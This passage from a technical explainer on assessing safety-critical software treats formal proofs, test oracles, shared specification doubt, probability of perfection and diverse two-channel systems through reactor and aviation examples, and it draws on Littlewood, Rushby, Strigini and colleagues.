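The multiplication is appropriate for some sideclaims. Suppose the sideclaim also includes the condition that the tests and the static analysis both examined the version of the program now installed in the plant. If both examined a different version, neither leg supports the claim. An assessor should therefore consider separately whether such a shared condition holds and whether the legs are independent.

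If she can't judge independence at all, she can use the *Fréchet bound*, which holds however the legs depend on each other. Confidence from two legs is at least the confidence from the stronger one:

confidence from both legs ≥ max(c₁, c₂)

Here the bound is 95%, which is the right figure if the static analysis is always wrong when the tests are wrong. At the other extreme, the two are never wrong together and her confidence is 100%. Bloomfield and Rushby offer the bound as a cautious figure for when nobody can justify assuming independence.

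The range is much wider when the legs are weak. With 49% confidence from each of two legs, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. For the reactor's proof and tests, at 90% and 81%, the lower bound is only 90% (last row of the table above).

An assessor who knows something about the dependence can improve on the bound by estimating how likely the second leg is to be wrong *given that the first is wrong*. If she puts this at 50% for the static analysis, because the same misunderstanding could have misled both teams, the combined doubt is 5% × 50%, or 2.5%, and her confidence is 97.5%.

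### Second legs that do not need the world model

The value of adding a second argument to a safety proof depends on how far that argument would still support the claim if the proof's world model were inadequate. Some arguments that look like extra evidence would not support it at all in that case.

Even a perfect second proof checker would remove only the assessor's 0.1% doubt about the proof. A second team that reviews the same proof and equation may find a copying error, but it won't discover a stiff rod without new measurements.

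Tests in a simulator built from the reactor equation have the same weakness. The simulated rod takes one unit of time because someone programmed it to, so the controller would pass every test even if the real rod took two. The tests could still reveal an error in the controller's code, but they can't reduce the 5% doubt about the model.

Evidence of a careful development process doesn't depend on the equation, but it supports the safety claim only indirectly. Careful engineers are more likely to have timed the rod properly, but they can still start from a wrong equation and correctly build the controller it specifies.

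Tests on the real plant are much better, because the rod moves at its actual speed whatever the equation predicts. But the tests can still depend on the model. ONR wants statistical tests drawn at random, in proportion to how often each kind of demand occurs in service. If engineers take those proportions from the model, and the model leaves out cold coolant, the tests will leave it out too. Engineers should take the proportions from plant records instead. ONR also wants on-site tests to use actual plant inputs as far as practicable, and a justification for any simulated inputs.

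Each test then needs a *test oracle*, a means of deciding whether the test succeeded. ONR warns that creating one can be hard. If the oracle is the thermometer the controller uses, and that thermometer reads too low, the tests may show no failures even though the proof's assumption is false. Using a separate instrument of a different type avoids this, as does inspecting the surrounding metal for damage.

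A simple backup can also depend on the model, which is easy to miss. Suppose a metal link melts at 550 degrees and releases the emergency coolant, which stops the heating two units of time later. The link needs no thermometer, rod or software. But someone still has to show that the coolant stops the heating before the core reaches 560 degrees, and that depends on how fast the core heats. According to the equation, the core takes about four units to get from 550 to 560 degrees if the rod is jammed halfway, but only 1.8 if the rod is stuck fully out, so in the second case the coolant comes too late. Even in the first case, the argument fails if the real core heats more than about twice as fast as the equation predicts.

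The earlier argument that the core contains too little fuel to reach 560 degrees depends only on the amount of fuel, the heat the fuel can release and the heat the core can absorb. It therefore holds even if the model is wrong about the rod, the thermometer and the heating rate.

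## When the proof and the tests share a doubt

A proof and a set of tests often start from the same document. Suppose the document sets the core's safe limit at 550 degrees. The engineers prove that the controller keeps the core below 550, then run the plant and count a test as passed if the core stays below 550. If a pipe bursts at 545, the proof still succeeds and so does every test. In the formulas for two argument legs, a mistake in the shared limit raises r, the probability that both sets of assumptions are false, but they treat r as a fixed input. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model where the shared doubt comes from and how the evidence changes it.

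### Six linked judgements

Their Bayesian network has six variables. An arrow runs to each variable from the ones it directly depends on.

| Variable | Possible values | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Right or wrong | None |
| Test oracle | Right or wrong | Specification |
| True pfd of the system | 0 to 1 | Specification |
| Verification result | Verified or not | Specification, true pfd |
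| Test result | No failures or some | Oracle, true pfd |
| Acceptance | Accept or reject | Verification result, test result |

Nobody can observe the first three directly. The arrow from the specification to the oracle is there because a team that misunderstood the requirements will probably repeat the mistake when it decides what counts as a failed test. The arrow to the true pfd reflects the assumption that building to a wrong specification tends to produce a worse system.

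Littlewood and Wright then make two deliberately pessimistic assumptions. If the specification is wrong, the proof succeeds for every system. If the oracle is wrong, the tests reveal no failures. When the oracle is right, a system with pfd s passes n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. When the specification is right, the proof usually succeeds for a perfect system and fails for an imperfect one, with a small chance of error each way. The claim is that the pfd is below 10⁻³, and the assessor accepts the system only if the proof succeeds and the tests show no failures.

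The model represents an assessor's beliefs as twelve numbers, such as her probability that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. Littlewood and Wright chose illustrative values to explore the model and did not measure them on any real project.

### How much the tests add

In one example, the assessor is 80% sure that the specification is right. If it is, she gives the system a 50% chance of being perfect, and only perfect systems pass the proof. If the specification is wrong, she gives the system a 20% chance of being perfect and otherwise expects a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of around 10⁻³. The system then passes all 4,602 tests.

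Of 1,000 hypothetical systems that match these beliefs, 800 have a correct specification, and the proof accepts the 400 of those that are perfect. It also accepts all 200 with a wrong specification, and 59 of those have a pfd above 10⁻³. After the proof alone, 59 of the 600 accepted systems are bad, so the doubt about the claim is 9.8%.

If the oracle is right in those 200 cases, the tests catch nearly all the bad systems, and the final doubt is 0.00022, or about 0.02%. If the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is, the tests catch none of them and the doubt stays at 0.098. The assessor's final doubt is more than 400 times higher in the second case, even though the proof, the test results and her 20% doubt about the specification are the same in both.

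Between these extremes, the final doubt is roughly proportional to the probability that the oracle is wrong *given that the specification is wrong*. If that probability is 10%, the doubt is 1.2%, and if it is 50%, the doubt is 5.5%. More tests hardly help. At 10%, even unlimited clean tests would leave a doubt of 1.3%, which is very slightly higher than after 4,602 tests because the extra tests would mostly rule out imperfect systems that already meet the claim.

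In another setting, the proof and the tests look equally strong. The doubt is 0.12 with the proof alone, 0.12 with 4,602 clean tests alone, and 0.045 with both, so adding either one to the other removes almost two thirds of the doubt. Multiplying the two doubts as if the proof and the tests were independent would give about 0.015, a third of the correct figure.

Even 0.045 is probably too favourable for most projects. Littlewood and Wright describe the covariance between the two kinds of error in this setting as 0.075, but the probabilities they list give −0.075. The assessor is 35% unsure of the specification and 50% unsure of the oracle, which would make both wrong 17.5% of the time if the errors were independent. She puts it at only 10%. In other words, she believes that a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle *less* likely. If we change only how often the errors coincide, the network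 gives these doubts:

| Probability that specification and oracle are both wrong | Proof alone | Tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as listed) | 12.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| 17.5% (independent) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| 25% | 12.0% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| 35% (oracle wrong whenever the specification is) | 12.0% | 13.2% | 11.6% |

The doubt from each leg alone is nearly the same in every row, so an assessor who examines the legs separately won't notice which row applies to her case.

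### Clean tests that lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also searched by computer for beliefs under which good news reduces confidence. In one example, the assessor starts out 99.6% confident in the claim. After 17,921 tests without a failure, she is only 66.8% confident.

Her expectations explain this. If the specification is right, she expects the system to be good but imperfect, failing about once in 2,500 demands, and gives it only a 0.4% chance of being perfect. A system with that failure rate meets the claim but should fail about seven times in 17,921 tests. If the specification is wrong, she expects the system to fail on about a third of all demands.

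Out of 100,000 systems matching her beliefs, about 99,400 have a right specification and a right oracle, but only about 660 of those pass every test. Another 164 have a right specification and a wrong oracle, and 409 have both wrong. All 573 pass, because a wrong oracle hides every failure. So a third of the systems with a clean record are the terrible ones, those with both wrong. Her confidence in the oracle falls from 99.4% to 53%, because a faulty oracle is now almost as likely an explanation for the clean record as a sound one.

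Seven failures would have reassured her more, because they would have shown that the oracle can detect failures and left her almost certain that the pfd is below 10⁻³. But the British nuclear industry would not accept any failure in these tests, regardless of the statistics.

### A successful proof that lowers confidence

A successful proof is evidence about its own specification. Let w be the probability that the specification is wrong, and g the probability that the system would pass a proof against a right one. If a wrong specification passes everything, then after the proof succeeds,

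P(specification wrong | proof succeeds) = w / (w + (1 − w)g)

A successful proof raises the doubt about the specification above w whenever g is below 1. In one case that Littlewood and Wright plot, w is 20% and g is 50%, so the doubt about the specification rises to 33%. The doubt about the claim still falls, from 21% to 12%, because the proof also rules out many bad systems that engineers built to a correct specification.

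The result can change if the tests have already removed those systems. Suppose the oracle is wrong exactly when the specification is. Of 1,000 systems, 671 pass all 4,602 tests, and 59 of those are bad, a doubt of 8.8%. The proof then rejects 104 of the 671. Almost all of those rejected meet the claim, because the remaining bad systems have wrong specifications and the proof can't reject them. That leaves 59 bad systems among 567, so the successful proof has raised the doubt from 8.8% to 10.4%.

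The computer search found larger drops. In one case, a successful proof with no tests cuts confidence in the claim from 99.97% to 77.1%, because the assessor thought only about one system in 1,000 would pass a proof against a correct specification. In another, she starts with 80.0% confidence. The proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. Littlewood and Wright found no case of the reverse, in which the proof and the clean tests each raise confidence alone, but both together give less confidence than the proof alone. They suspect their model rules this out.

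If a successful proof would lower the assessor's confidence, a failed one must raise it, because her present confidence is the average of her confidence after each outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is. In the example with 671 systems, a failed proof would cut her doubt from 8.8% to about 0.2%. In this model only a correct specification can reject a system, so a failed proof would mean that both the specification and the oracle are correct.

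Few engineers would treat a failed proof as good news, which is a reason to question the assumption that a wrong specification passes every system. A specification can also be wrong in a way that makes the proof harder, as a limit of 540 degrees might be. If a wrong specification instead passes half of all systems, whatever their quality, the same successful proof lowers the doubt from 8.8% to 6.3%. The original assumption is meant to be pessimistic about bad systems, but it also determines whether a successful proof counts for or against the claim. Littlewood and Wright think a somewhat weaker assumption could still make a successful proof count against the claim, given certain beliefs.

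### Proofs that succeed too easily

The assumption is exactly right for one kind of mistake. Suppose an engineer means to write that the core starts between 510 and 550 degrees, but writes "below 510 and above 550". No temperature satisfies both conditions. The theorem then has the form "if something impossible is true at the start, the core never overheats", which is true of every controller, including one that never moves the rod. Such a specification is *empty* because it rules out no controller.

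A proof against an empty specification always succeeds, and usually quickly. Suppose the assessor gives a 2% chance that the specification is empty. If the engineers gave themselves a 90% chance of success against a meaningful specification, their success raises her doubt only to 2.2%. If the theorem was hard and they gave themselves a 10% chance of proving it at the first attempt, succeeding at that attempt should raise her doubt to about 17%.

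One way to check the setup behind a safety proof is to use it to try to prove that an obviously dangerous controller is safe. If the prover accepts a controller that leaves the control rod outside the reactor core, something is wrong with the specification, the model or the prover. If it produces a counterexample, such as a run that reaches 551 degrees, the specification rules out at least some dangerous behavior. If the prover runs out of time, the check is inconclusive, since a prover can also fail to find a proof of a true theorem.

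A specification can pass this check and still be incomplete. IronFleet's specification, for example, was substantial but still allowed repeated requests. Each deliberately broken controller tests only whether the specification excludes that controller's fault.

### One world model behind the proof and the simulator

The proof about the reactor depends on the world model as well as the specification, so the model belongs in the same place in the network as the specification. An inadequate model can lead the engineers to design a bad controller, allow a proof that the controller is safe, and distort the tests.

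A simulator built from the proof's own equation gives the worst case in the earlier range of 0.00022 to 0.098, because the simulator is wrong about the plant whenever the equation is.

Partial sharing is harder to notice. Suppose the engineers write a second simulator from scratch but take the core's heating rate from the same handbook. The two programs can model the rod differently and still contain the same error in the heating rate. An assessor who thinks that half of the possible errors in the model are shared in this way should put the probability that the simulator will fail to reveal a model error at about 50%, even if different people wrote every line of it.

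Tests on the real plant don't remove the link either, if the model affects how people read the results. If the equation predicts a peak of 549.9 degrees and the thermometer shows 552, an engineer who trusts the equation may blame a faulty sensor and discard the reading. The oracle then misses the failures that would have shown that the model was wrong. The link can also arise when engineers derive the system, the oracle and the test generator from the same specification, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe in their adaptation of Littlewood and Wright's network.

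The proof's success also affects δ, because δ has to reflect what the assessor believes after she knows the result. Suppose she had a 5% doubt about the model beforehand and gave the controller an 80% chance of passing in an adequate model. If she assumes that an inadequate model would pass any controller, δ rises to 6.2%. If she had given the controller only a 10% chance of passing in an adequate model, δ would rise to 34%. Both figures are upper limits, because some inadequate models make the proof harder. If the model makes the rod slower than it really is, for example, a successful proof is no reason for suspicion.

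### How far to trust the surprises

Littlewood and Wright say their results leave largely open whether these effects occur when real experts judge real systems. They concede that some of the beliefs behind the most striking examples look unrealistic, such as near certainty that a specification is right. Their pessimistic assumptions may have exaggerated the effects. They also left out the possibility that the tests don't represent real use.

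They did not expect these results when they built the model, and they take their surprise as a warning. Someone who types twelve numbers into a program and reads off the resulting confidence could easily miss that one more piece of favourable evidence would lower it. The idea of multi-legged arguments comes from backup systems. When either of two protection systems can shut down a reactor, the pair is never less reliable than the better one. The examples show that the same guarantee doesn't hold for confidence in arguments.

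Later work found a similar effect without a faulty specification. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assuming independent tests can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high probability of failure on demand may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they calculate the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs.

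In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim that it is at most 10⁻⁴. If she has any suspicion that failures cluster, failure-free tests first raise her worst-case confidence and eventually lower it. If the tests are independent, a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has only about a 0.005% chance of passing a million of them. But if the tests all succeed or fail together, a system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of them. This could happen if the tests were all too easy or the oracle missed the failures.

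Salako and Zhao found two ways to avoid this problem. One applies if the system might have no faults at all. Clean tests then can't undermine the claim in this way, because a perfect system would also produce an endless clean record. Suppose the assessor is 70% confident that the system is perfect and gives a 10% chance that failures cluster. Her worst-case confidence then climbs towards 87.5% as clean tests accumulate. To get beyond that, she needs other evidence to tell a perfect system from an imperfect one whose tests all succeed together.

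A few failed tests can also resolve the problem. A failure followed by many successes shows that the tests don't all succeed or fail together, so confidence can eventually approach certainty, though each failure greatly increases the number of tests required. Salako and Zhao's calculations are worst cases for illustrative beliefs, and they don't show how often real assessors hold such beliefs.

### Checks for shared doubt

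An assessor can draw the network for her own plant before she has any numbers. She lists every document, equation, instrument and person the proof relies on, makes a second list for the tests, and looks for anything on both. For the reactor, both lists would include the 550-degree limit and perhaps the engineer who chose it.

She should then check what the theorem claims. In a study of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that formally checks proofs written in ordinary language, students who were unsure of a proof did not immediately become more confident when the system marked the whole proof as verified. Their confidence rose substantially when they checked that each formal step matched what they had meant. The students were doing mathematics rather than assessing safety, but their caution was sensible. An engineer who didn't write the reactor's specification could explain it in plain words to the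 plant's operators and ask them what it leaves out.

The oracle needs its own test. The engineers can feed it recordings of known failures and count how many it flags, much as they test a monitor by causing faults deliberately. Somebody who hasn't read the specification should choose the recordings, for example from accident reports, because failures chosen from the specification can't reveal what it omits. The burst pipe at 545 degrees would be a good failure to include.

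Improving the shared document before anyone derives tests from it also helps. In Bloomfield and Rushby's network, the assessor can require a high rating for the specification's *testability*, meaning how likely tests based on it are to reveal whether it is right. They report that this lowers the chance that an incorrect system passes its tests from 33% to 13%. Their printed inputs give about 14% and 8%, and can't give 33%, because no entry in their table lets an incorrect system pass more than 30% of the time. The requirement lowers the chance with either set of figures, though they say they made the numbers up. They also suggest separate reviews of the oracle.

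Before the tests begin, the assessor should write down how many failures she expects, how likely she thinks the proof is to succeed, and how each possible result would change her confidence. If she expects seven failures and sees none, she can investigate the oracle before anyone counts the clean record as evidence of safety. If a failed proof would reassure her, she should reconsider her beliefs about wrong specifications. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an early account of Bloomfield and Rushby's method, adds a sideclaim that the network itself is valid, which needs its own justification.

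A numerical assessment requires an estimate of how likely the oracle is to be wrong if the specification is wrong. People rarely ask for this estimate, and an engineer asked only whether the oracle is reliable may answer for the case in which the specification is right.

She can then calculate how reliable the oracle has to be. Suppose she has a 20% doubt about the specification and needs 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³. The proof and the 4,602 clean tests are enough only if the oracle would be wrong in fewer than about 8% of the cases where the specification is wrong. She will find that hard to defend if the same people wrote the specification and the oracle from the same notes. Having a separate team write the oracle from the plant's accident records would then help more than another 4,602 tests.

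## Treating the proof as evidence that the system never fails

The reactor assessor's doubts about the model, the specification and the proof checker add up to 7.1%. This figure can't be compared directly with a requirement of one failure in a billion hours. That requirement is a rate, which applies to every hour, so the chance of a failure grows as the system runs. Much of the assessor's doubt is about fixed facts, such as which rod drive the manufacturer fitted. If those facts match the proof's assumptions, the core won't overheat, however long the reactor runs.

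### The probability of perfection

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, turned this difference into a calculation. In their sense, a system is *perfect* if it will never fail in its intended operation. For safety, only dangerous failures count, so a perfect system may still print the wrong date. The *probability of perfection*, written θ, is the assessor's probability that the system is perfect. A perfect system survives any number of demands, so for every N

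P(no failure in N demands) ≥ θ

A proof that harm is impossible supports a figure for θ. If the model is adequate, the specification is right and the proof is valid, the system is perfect. So once δ includes the doubts about all three,

θ ≥ 1 − δ

For the reactor, this gives a probability of perfection of at least 92.9%. The true figure may be higher, because a system can be perfect even if the proof about it is unsound. For instance, if harm means passing 560 degrees, the slow rod doesn't count as an imperfection. But δ has to cover the plant's whole life, since a 5% doubt about next year doesn't cover the year after. The argument suits design faults, which are present from the first day, but parts that wear out need a separate estimate.

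Bertolino and Strigini compare three kinds of system. The table shows the chance that each never fails during its lifetime, for three values of the probability of failure on demand (pfd). A demand is one call on the nuclear system, one flight or one car trip.

| System | Demands in its life | pfd 10⁻³ | pfd 10⁻⁷ | pfd 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system of a nuclear plant | 60 | 94% | 99.9994% | 99.999994% |
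| Critical system on 400 airliners | 3.6 million | about 0% | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | about 0% | about 0% | 5% |

With θ = 90%, the chance of no failures is at least 90% in every row. This minimum is lower than the chance that a pfd of 10⁻³ gives the nuclear system, which has to work only 60 times. For the airliners it is higher than a pfd of 10⁻⁷ would give, and for the cars it is far higher than a pfd of 10⁻⁹ would give, which is a level nobody could demonstrate by testing.

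American aviation rules require that catastrophic failures be "not anticipated to occur" in the entire life of an aircraft type. The figure of one in a billion per hour is only an aid to judging this. A 90% probability that a type has no faults arguably meets the requirement, but Rushby (2020) points out in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that regulators who approve ten types on this basis should expect one to have faults.

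θ also doesn't indicate how badly an imperfect system behaves. The guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail. The Space Shuttle's software was delivered with a fault that disrupted more than 1% of its start-ups. Bertolino and Strigini therefore want realistic tests even when the case for perfection is good.

These tests can be fairly modest. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that early nuclear regulators in effect assumed the software was faulty and asked for tests showing a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻³. If they had accepted 90% confidence in perfection, they could have reached the same overall figure by showing that the software, if faulty, had a pfd below 10⁻². At 99% confidence, that takes 459 clean tests instead of 4,603. The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ in effect rests on the opposite assumption, that a faulty system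 fails at once, so confidence in perfection would have to reach 99.9999999%, which Bloomfield and Rushby call completely implausible.

### What a clean record adds

Suppose the system has now met n demands without a failure. Every perfect system would have done so. Let x be the chance that an imperfect one would have. The overall chance of such a record is then θ + (1 − θ)x.

If the imperfect system fails with probability q on each demand, independently, then x = (1 − q)ⁿ. Its chance of getting through N further demands as well is (1 − q)^(n+N), which equals x^(1+N/n). By the definition of conditional probability,

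P(no failure in the next N | none in the first n) = [θ + (1 − θ)x^(1+N/n)] / [θ + (1 − θ)x]

The assessor can take θ from the proof and n from the plant's records, but she has no good source for x. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts could supply it. People learn to judge probabilities when they find out quickly whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but experts on critical software rarely find out. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore use the value of x that gives the worst result.

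To find the worst value, suppose that N = n and that θ = 90% for 1,000 systems, so 900 are perfect and 100 are not.

| Chance that an imperfect system passes the first n demands (x) | Imperfect systems that pass | Of these, number that fail in the next n | Chance that a system with a clean record fails in the next n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 48.7% | 49 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 0.5% |

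An imperfect system that fails often seldom reaches the second period, and one that hardly ever fails is unlikely to fail there, so the worst case lies between them. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives x² + 18x − 9 = 0, so the worst x is about 0.487, and the chance of no failure is 97.4%. If n is 1,000, this worst system fails about once in 1,400 demands, so it can get through the first period without failing and then fail in the second.

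The assessor doesn't know how pfds are distributed among imperfect systems, but Strigini and Povyakalo prove that variation in them can't make the result any worse. Suppose x, the chance of passing the first n demands, is 20% for half of the imperfect systems and 80% for the other half, so it averages 50%. If x were 50% for all of them, 25% would get through 2n demands. With the mixture, the figure is the average of 4% and 64%, or 34%. Any mixture does at least as well as a uniform group with the same average x, because raising x to a power above 1 gives a convex curve.

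Minimising over x for other values of θ and N gives these guarantees:

| θ | Next n/10 demands | Next n demands | Next 10n demands | Any number of demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |

If θ is zero, the formula reduces to x^(N/n), which can be arbitrarily close to zero. So however many clean tests there are, they can't by themselves guarantee any positive chance of survival to an assessor with no other beliefs about the system. If she considers every pfd equally plausible, the system has only about an even chance of surviving the next n demands. A proof she trusts at 90% raises that chance to at least 97.4%.

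The guarantee for a single demand has a simple form. For any n and any x, the probability that the next demand fails is at most

(1 − θ) / (2.718 × θ × n)

where 2.718 is the mathematical constant e. With θ = 90% and 4,603 clean demands, this is just under 9 in a million. Model doubt is still there, but clean operation steadily reduces the risk that comes from it.

This reasoning is now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, then searches all the probability distributions that fit those beliefs for the one with the worst consequences. The 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues used it to bound the average probability of failure on demand (pfd). In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby still cited it as a way to combine an assessor's confidence with failure-free tests or early deployment.

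### Pessimism that backfires

Starting with an assumption that sounds pessimistic doesn't remove the need to search for the worst case. For example, an assessor might treat every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally plausible if the system is imperfect. An imperfect system would then fail half the time on average and would almost never survive 1,000 demands, so a clean record makes perfection look nearly certain. With θ = 90%, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands is then 0.006%, whereas the worst case is 2.6%. Strigini and Povyakalo call this kind of conservatism deceptive.

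They also warn against reusing a worst case for a different question. In the example with 1,000 systems, 949 have a clean record in the worst case and 900 of those are perfect, so θ seems to have risen to 94.9%. An assessor who starts her next calculation from that figure may be too optimistic. If imperfect systems fail extremely rarely, nearly all of them also have clean records, and θ is still about 90%. She should start from the original 90% each time and use the full length of the record.

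### From test flights to a whole fleet

An aircraft type may make only about 1,000 test flights before approval, and then 100 million or more flights in service. As of 2019, the Airbus A320 series had made over 150 million. With θ = 90%, the test flights barely improve the guarantee over so many flights. But as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

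Rushby gives a rule of thumb for such steps. If θ is above 90%, the chance of survival is well above θ as long as the clean record covers more than a tenth of all the demands, past and future. "Well above" overstates the gain near that limit, since the formula gives 92.9% when θ is 90% and the record covers exactly a tenth. For regulators who want 97%, the fleet's total experience can at most double at each step.

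The 2.6% chance of a failure can't apply to every doubling of the flight record, because the worst-case imperfect system is different for each doubling. The worst one for the second 1,000 flights fails about once in 1,400 flights, and would almost certainly have failed by the 10,000th. Going from 1,000 flights to 150 million takes about 17 doublings, and a 2.6% chance of failure in each, given a clean record so far, would make the overall chance about 36%, above the 10% limit that follows from θ.

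Bloomfield and Rushby believe this is the first plausible statistical model of why aircraft certification has worked so well. It fits the record, but they built it after the fact, and it is hard to check against fault counts because the best software shows hardly any faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed experiments to validate the step from confidence in fault-freeness to predictions of failure-free operation.

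Rushby says the Boeing 737 Max crashes don't invalidate the analysis, because the flight-control system responsible appears to have violated every principle of safety engineering. This defends the formula, but it doesn't justify a high θ. An assessor usually can't tell in advance which developers have violated those principles, so she should lower θ to account for how often this happens.

Each of the three verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had at least one fault, so a finished proof doesn't automatically deserve 90% confidence. Bertolino and Strigini think confidence above 90% is plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a proof that rules out one specific kind of failure. They would base the figure on how often similar proofs have missed defects, but note that nobody was collecting those statistics.

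Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that counting faults could also help estimate the chance that a program has none. Suppose programs of a certain kind contain two faults on average before verification, and verification removes 95% of them, leaving an average of 0.1 per program. If faults arise and escape independently, about 90% of the programs will have none. This estimate requires knowing how many faults past programs really had, and years of operation without failures can't establish that with certainty.

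### A second channel that may be perfect

The probability of perfection also helps with a problem that Sizewell B left open. The plant's designers multiplied the pfds of its two protection systems, or *channels*, either of which can shut the reactor down. This assumes the channels fail independently.

The two channels may not fail independently, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on no others. Each channel then has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. If their failures are independent among the hard demands, both channels fail on 1% of those, so the pair has a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the two channels' pfds would give 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times too low.

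Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, replace the second pfd with a different number. Channel A is complex and has a pfd of p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, and p_B is the probability that it isn't. The pair fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. As a worst case, they assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

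P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

This multiplication is valid because B is either perfect or imperfect on a permanent basis, and doesn't change from one demand to the next. If we already know p_A and p_B, a failure of A on a hard demand is no further evidence about whether B is perfect. In the example, if there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the pair has a pfd of at most 10⁻⁵, even though the hard demands are as hard as before.

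Littlewood and Rushby stress that "has a valid proof" can't replace "is perfect" in this argument. A channel with a valid proof can still fail if the specification is wrong. For a channel with an impossibility proof, p_B is therefore at most δ, where δ includes the doubts about the specification and the checker.

### How dependence comes back

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If channel A fails in testing, she may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and that should also lower her confidence in channel B. As with δ and h, she then needs to take the mean of the product instead of multiplying the two means.

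Littlewood and Rushby suggest putting all of this shared doubt into one number, C, and assuming that both channels are certain to fail if the shared doubt is justified. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates if there is no shared fault. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², it is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from C. If a better proof lowered P_B to 10⁻⁴, the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵.

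The calculation is sound, but 10⁻⁵ is a very small doubt. Littlewood and Rushby defend that figure by arguing that the channels share only the most basic safety requirements, which the whole safety case examines, and that British assessors commonly reject claims below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ anyway. The reactor assessor has a 2% doubt about her specification. If both channels rely on the same limit of 550 degrees, that 2% belongs in C, and the bound can't be lower than 2%. She can reduce it by showing that a wrong limit would rarely cause harm, but not by multiplying by the second channel's figure.

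Littlewood and Rushby also argue that hard demands shouldn't link the assessor's beliefs about A and B, because A's failures on particular demands have no bearing on a proof that covers every demand. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) are less sure, because a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is difficult, which could reasonably lower the assessor's confidence in B. This seems right for a proof with a hand-written specification, since a difficult problem is also difficult to specify.

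Shared faults do occur. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was generating correct commands for the pumps but couldn't send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both faults to one mistaken idea of what counts as a healthy fuel computer.

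A monitor that works exactly as specified can still cause danger if it checks the wrong thing. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the main instruments while the pilots were trying to regain control.

### Proofs that allow a small probability of failure

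A proof with ε above zero can support the claim that the pfd is at most ε, but not that the system is perfect. Zhao and colleagues call a system *quasi-perfect* if its pfd is below a limit so small that it will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor's protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, its pfd must be no higher than about 10⁻⁴.

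If channel B may be quasi-perfect, the bound for two channels becomes

P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

where p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. Setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's result again.

For a single system, the guarantee weakens as ε grows. If there is a 90% probability that the system's probability of failure on demand is at most ε, and it has handled 1,000 demands without failing, then the guaranteed minimum probability that it handles the next 1,000 without failing is 97.4% when ε is zero, 97.3% when ε is 10⁻⁶, and 88.1% when ε is 10⁻⁴.

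Over a long life, even a pfd of 10⁻⁶ matters. A system with that pfd has only a 37% chance of surviving a million demands. If there is a 10% doubt about the claimed pfd, then before the system has any operating record, the guaranteed chance of surviving them is 90% of 37%, or 33%. An impossibility proof with the same doubt would guarantee 90%. Tightening ε from 10⁻⁶ achieved almost nothing in the plant example because the calculation covered only one year. Each demand adds to the risk from ε, while doubt about a settled fact counts only once. At that level of doubt, the two contribute about equally after 100,000 demands.

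Clean tests can raise worst-case confidence that a system is quasi-perfect, but not that it is strictly perfect, because no number of tests can distinguish a perfect system from one with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³⁰. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the limit for quasi-perfection is a pfd of 10⁻⁶, and an assessor starts with 90% confidence in perfection and a 7.4% chance that the pfd is above about 0.0014. Her worst-case doubt that the system is quasi-perfect falls from 10% to 4.7% after 1,000 clean tests, 2.5% after 100,000, and about one in a million after 10 million.

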